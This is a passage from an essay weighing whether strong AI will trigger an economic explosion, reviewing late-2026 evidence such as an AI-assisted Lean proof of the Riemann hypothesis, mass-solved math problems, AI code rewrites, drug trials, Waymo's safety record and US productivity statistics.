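**People could hold back.** A government could let machines work in medicine, law and engineering but forbid them to develop their own successors. This would preserve nearly all the benefits of strong AI, so if it worked, it would support "transformative". Broader limits on where companies could use AI at all would support only "useful". Competition would make such restraint hard to maintain. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge's 1993 essay already relied on competition, since he argued that people would stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first. They add that believing AI will be transformative itself pushes people to build it before others do. Restraint would have to hold in every country with enough chips, year after year. The huge data centres needed to train the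 largest models are hard to hide, which would help enforcement, but software research is much easier to conceal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies heavily on slow adoption, which would do little to prevent an explosion. A hospital may need ten years to trust a new system, but an AI company can use its own model on the day it finishes training, without having to persuade customers or, usually, get a regulator's approval. Slow adoption could therefore keep strong AI at the "useful" stage in most of the economy without preventing an explosion in the AI industry, where one would start.

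The third claim can matter even if an explosion is only delayed. If chip supply or restraint delayed it for ten years and the economy grew at 10% a year in the meantime, output would grow to 2.6 times its starting level, compared with 1.2 times at the old rate of 2%. But hardly anyone would notice a delay of ten months.

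## What powerful AI had changed by late 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are a partial test of how much AI can change the world before people agree that a singularity has happened. Researchers dispute whether these systems count as strong AI, but they came closer than any earlier system. Their clearest effects were in mathematics, where in six months they helped settle more of the best-known open problems than people had in the previous three decades. Over the same months, the American economy looked fairly ordinary.

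### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by at most about √x · log x / (8π). For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate would be within about 1.1 million of that.

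In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model failed, but it raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove were on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and said it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

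Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of his letter. Its timeline runs from a result OpenAI published on 6 October to 16 November, so the work took about six weeks.

Alpöge says he chose the direction himself. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One of those proofs uses a function that equals zero many times over at the same point, a kind of repetition that is hard to find among whole numbers. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered the work towards a case that resembled it. Claude then supplied many of the technical steps. The one he singles out involves a chain of theta lifts, constructions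 that each imitate some of the missing repetition. Claude suggested making the chain about √X long for a sum over the first X numbers. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

This is one participant's account, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. It suggests that an expert's sense of direction still mattered. In the earlier attempt, Alpöge only examined the results afterwards, and Claude fell well short. But Anthropic may also have had a stronger model by October, so comparing the two attempts doesn't show how much he contributed.

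### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. With a file of that kind, the main worry is that the code might prove a slightly different statement or exploit a fault in the checking software. In a joint statement the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed four things that volunteers had confirmed:

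1. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent comparison tools agreed on this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, and two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

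The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and also covers a wider family of functions. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of its original length, and the shorter version also passed checking.

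So the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can say why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, an expert on computer-checked proofs at Imperial College London, as saying "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove.

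Computers are also checking human mathematics much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. By November they could do it in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that no single person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

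### Counting the solved problems

Because one famous proof could reflect a lucky choice of problem, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) looks for a broader pattern by ranking open problems according to how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

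Counting mentions measures fame rather than importance, and AI companies have a reason to aim at famous problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) avoids that bias by having language models compare problems in pairs and judge which matters more. Its weakness is that the judges come from some of the same companies as the solvers. The wave shows up in this list too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 90 of the 372 problems on which OpenAI released results on 6 October were in the top 500.

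Leech and colleagues also roughly estimate the cost. Each result used between $100 and $1,000 of computing, and the model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the true cost was perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is still far less than the salary of a mathematician who might spend a year on one such problem. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October, and only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

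Both analyses count against some people's suspicion that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching. Counterexamples made up 21% of the October results, and djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The models seem to draw heavily on existing ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two very different problems, and was "stunned" by the creativity. A model trained on published papers can try known tricks on far more problems than any person has time for.

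That also suggests that the record pace could fall even while the machines keep improving. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, warned in September that people and machines were using up good open problems faster than new ones appeared. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a particular distant digit of π, but most teach nothing. He compared this to running out of drinking water beside an ocean. Thorstad's fishing pond illustrates the same limit.

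Outside mathematics, the results have changed little so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once somebody understands them, as mathematical ideas often do, but that could take decades.

### Software, medicine and cars

Mathematicians could use Lean, a proof assistant, to confirm the largest result in their field's history in a day. Other fields have no equivalent tool, and AI's progress in each depends a good deal on how long it takes to find out whether the work is right.

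Rewriting an existing program in a new language comes closest, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same tests. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to Rust in 11 days, as the only engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, describes a larger job at GitHub, where one engineer, supported by a team, led a rebuild in Rust of the software behind the company's coding agent. The rebuild took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines. The AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

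The engineer estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, though many companies would never have attempted it. Rewrites also suit AI unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, while decisions about what to build are harder to test.

Medicine is at the other extreme. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine treated the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Insilico says it needed only about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, so even if AI had cut that stage to nothing, patients would get the drug just 18 months sooner. AI could save more time by picking candidates that are less likely to fail, since most drugs that enter human trials never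 reach patients, but it will take many trials to find out whether it does.

Roads and regulators both determined how fast driverless cars spread. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. That month, *Fortune* reported a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it covers enough miles to compare injury rates, though not death rates. The US has little more than one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

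California nevertheless barred the cars from freeways on 11 November. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. A low average crash rate doesn't reassure a regulator about a car that fails to respond to police, and a fault in shared software can affect every car at once. The cars also took years to drive the 270 million miles, which amount to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in one year.

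Waymo's cars are only narrow AI, but if they spread everywhere, they would change cities and put millions of drivers out of work.

### The economy in the third quarter of 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. This is fast for a rich country, but it isn't good evidence that AI was making people more productive, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it.

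Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, and their plans for 2026, as listed by *Fortune* that October, came to as much as $740 billion. The increase, about $330 billion, is roughly 1% of American output. Some of the money went on imported equipment and buildings abroad, which add nothing to American output, so these four companies' direct boost to growth was probably less than one percentage point. Other companies were also building, and consumers were spending more.

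The effect of using AI should show up in output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and about equal to its average since the 1940s.

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, the *International Business Times* reported in December, and 2026 was on course to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. A falling labour share is one of Nordhaus's signs of an approaching singularity. But a boom in profits at chip makers and cloud companies would also lower labour's share, which had been falling slowly for decades before ChatGPT was released.

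Aggregates like these can't separate AI from everything else that happened in the same year. Experiments can, although the best-known ones tested much weaker systems:

- Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. New workers gained the most and the best workers hardly gained at all.
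- METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed that it had made them about 20% faster.
- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but the effect on their earnings and hours was close to zero.

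METR's trial is the best reason to be careful with the GitHub engineer's estimate and any other based on people's sense of how much time they saved. It is weak evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026. The Danish study is more useful for estimating effects on the wider economy. If half of all workers saved 3% of their time and used it as productively as the rest of their working hours, output per hour would rise by about 1.5% in total. Spread over three years, that is half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation in productivity growth.

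### Two readings of the gap

One explanation for why AI changed mathematics before the economy is that it is spreading as earlier technologies did. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did pick up from about 1995. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect a similar delay. Companies that are reorganising can look less productive for a while, because they pay people to redesign the work and statisticians don't count the new design as output. On this explanation, mathematics changed first because it needs no factories, patients or permits, and because mathematicians can use Lean to check a proof immediately.

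The other explanation is that an explosion would look like this early on. Suppose AI's contribution begins at 0.1% of a year's output and doubles every six months:

| Year | Contribution at the end, as a share of starting output | Added to growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 6.4% | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 25.6% | 19.2 points |

In the first year, nobody could distinguish this from an ordinary good year. The figures are invented, and the doubling might not continue, but they show why normal statistics in 2026 can't rule out an explosion. Those statistics don't support one either, because a technology that was never going to explode would produce the same first row.

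Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof favours the second reading. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that the methods behind it should work for "anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He also answers the suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy, by noting that people had named this one in advance as a warning sign. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes the argument seriously but raises the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

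Yudkowsky is right that much of AI research is testable, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up that research. But a company can't test a research direction the way Lean checks a proof. It has to train a model, wait, and judge what the result means. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence about the part of AI research that resembles mathematics, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

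Forecasts of the proof were badly wrong. Williams notes that Tao had recently guessed an AI-assisted proof would come in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems before the end of 2026. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035. People who study a field closely can miss a sudden change in it, so a general feeling that the economy is behaving normally deserves little weight.

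More specific observations over the next few years would help to tell the two readings apart:

| Where to look | Gradual spread | Early explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Stays near double the old rate, or falls back as the easily tested jobs run out | Rises to four or eight times the old rate without a matching rise in chips |
| Work with no quick test, such as choosing research directions | People go on doing it, with AI as an assistant | AI takes it over within a year or two of the testable work |
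| Output per hour | Grows half a point to one point faster for a decade, first in companies that reorganised | Growth passes 5% a year and keeps rising |
| Chip factories and power stations | Take as long to build as they do now | Go up much faster, because machines do more of the building |

The first two rows matter most, because they would change earliest. Output per hour might look normal until an explosion was well under way. Labour's share of income isn't in the table because it could fall in either case.

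Both readings could also be partly right, with AI research speeding up enormously while the national statistics mainly recorded the slower parts of the economy. By late 2026 the economic figures fitted gradual spread well. The doubled pace at Anthropic fitted it less well, because electric motors never did much of the work of designing better motors.
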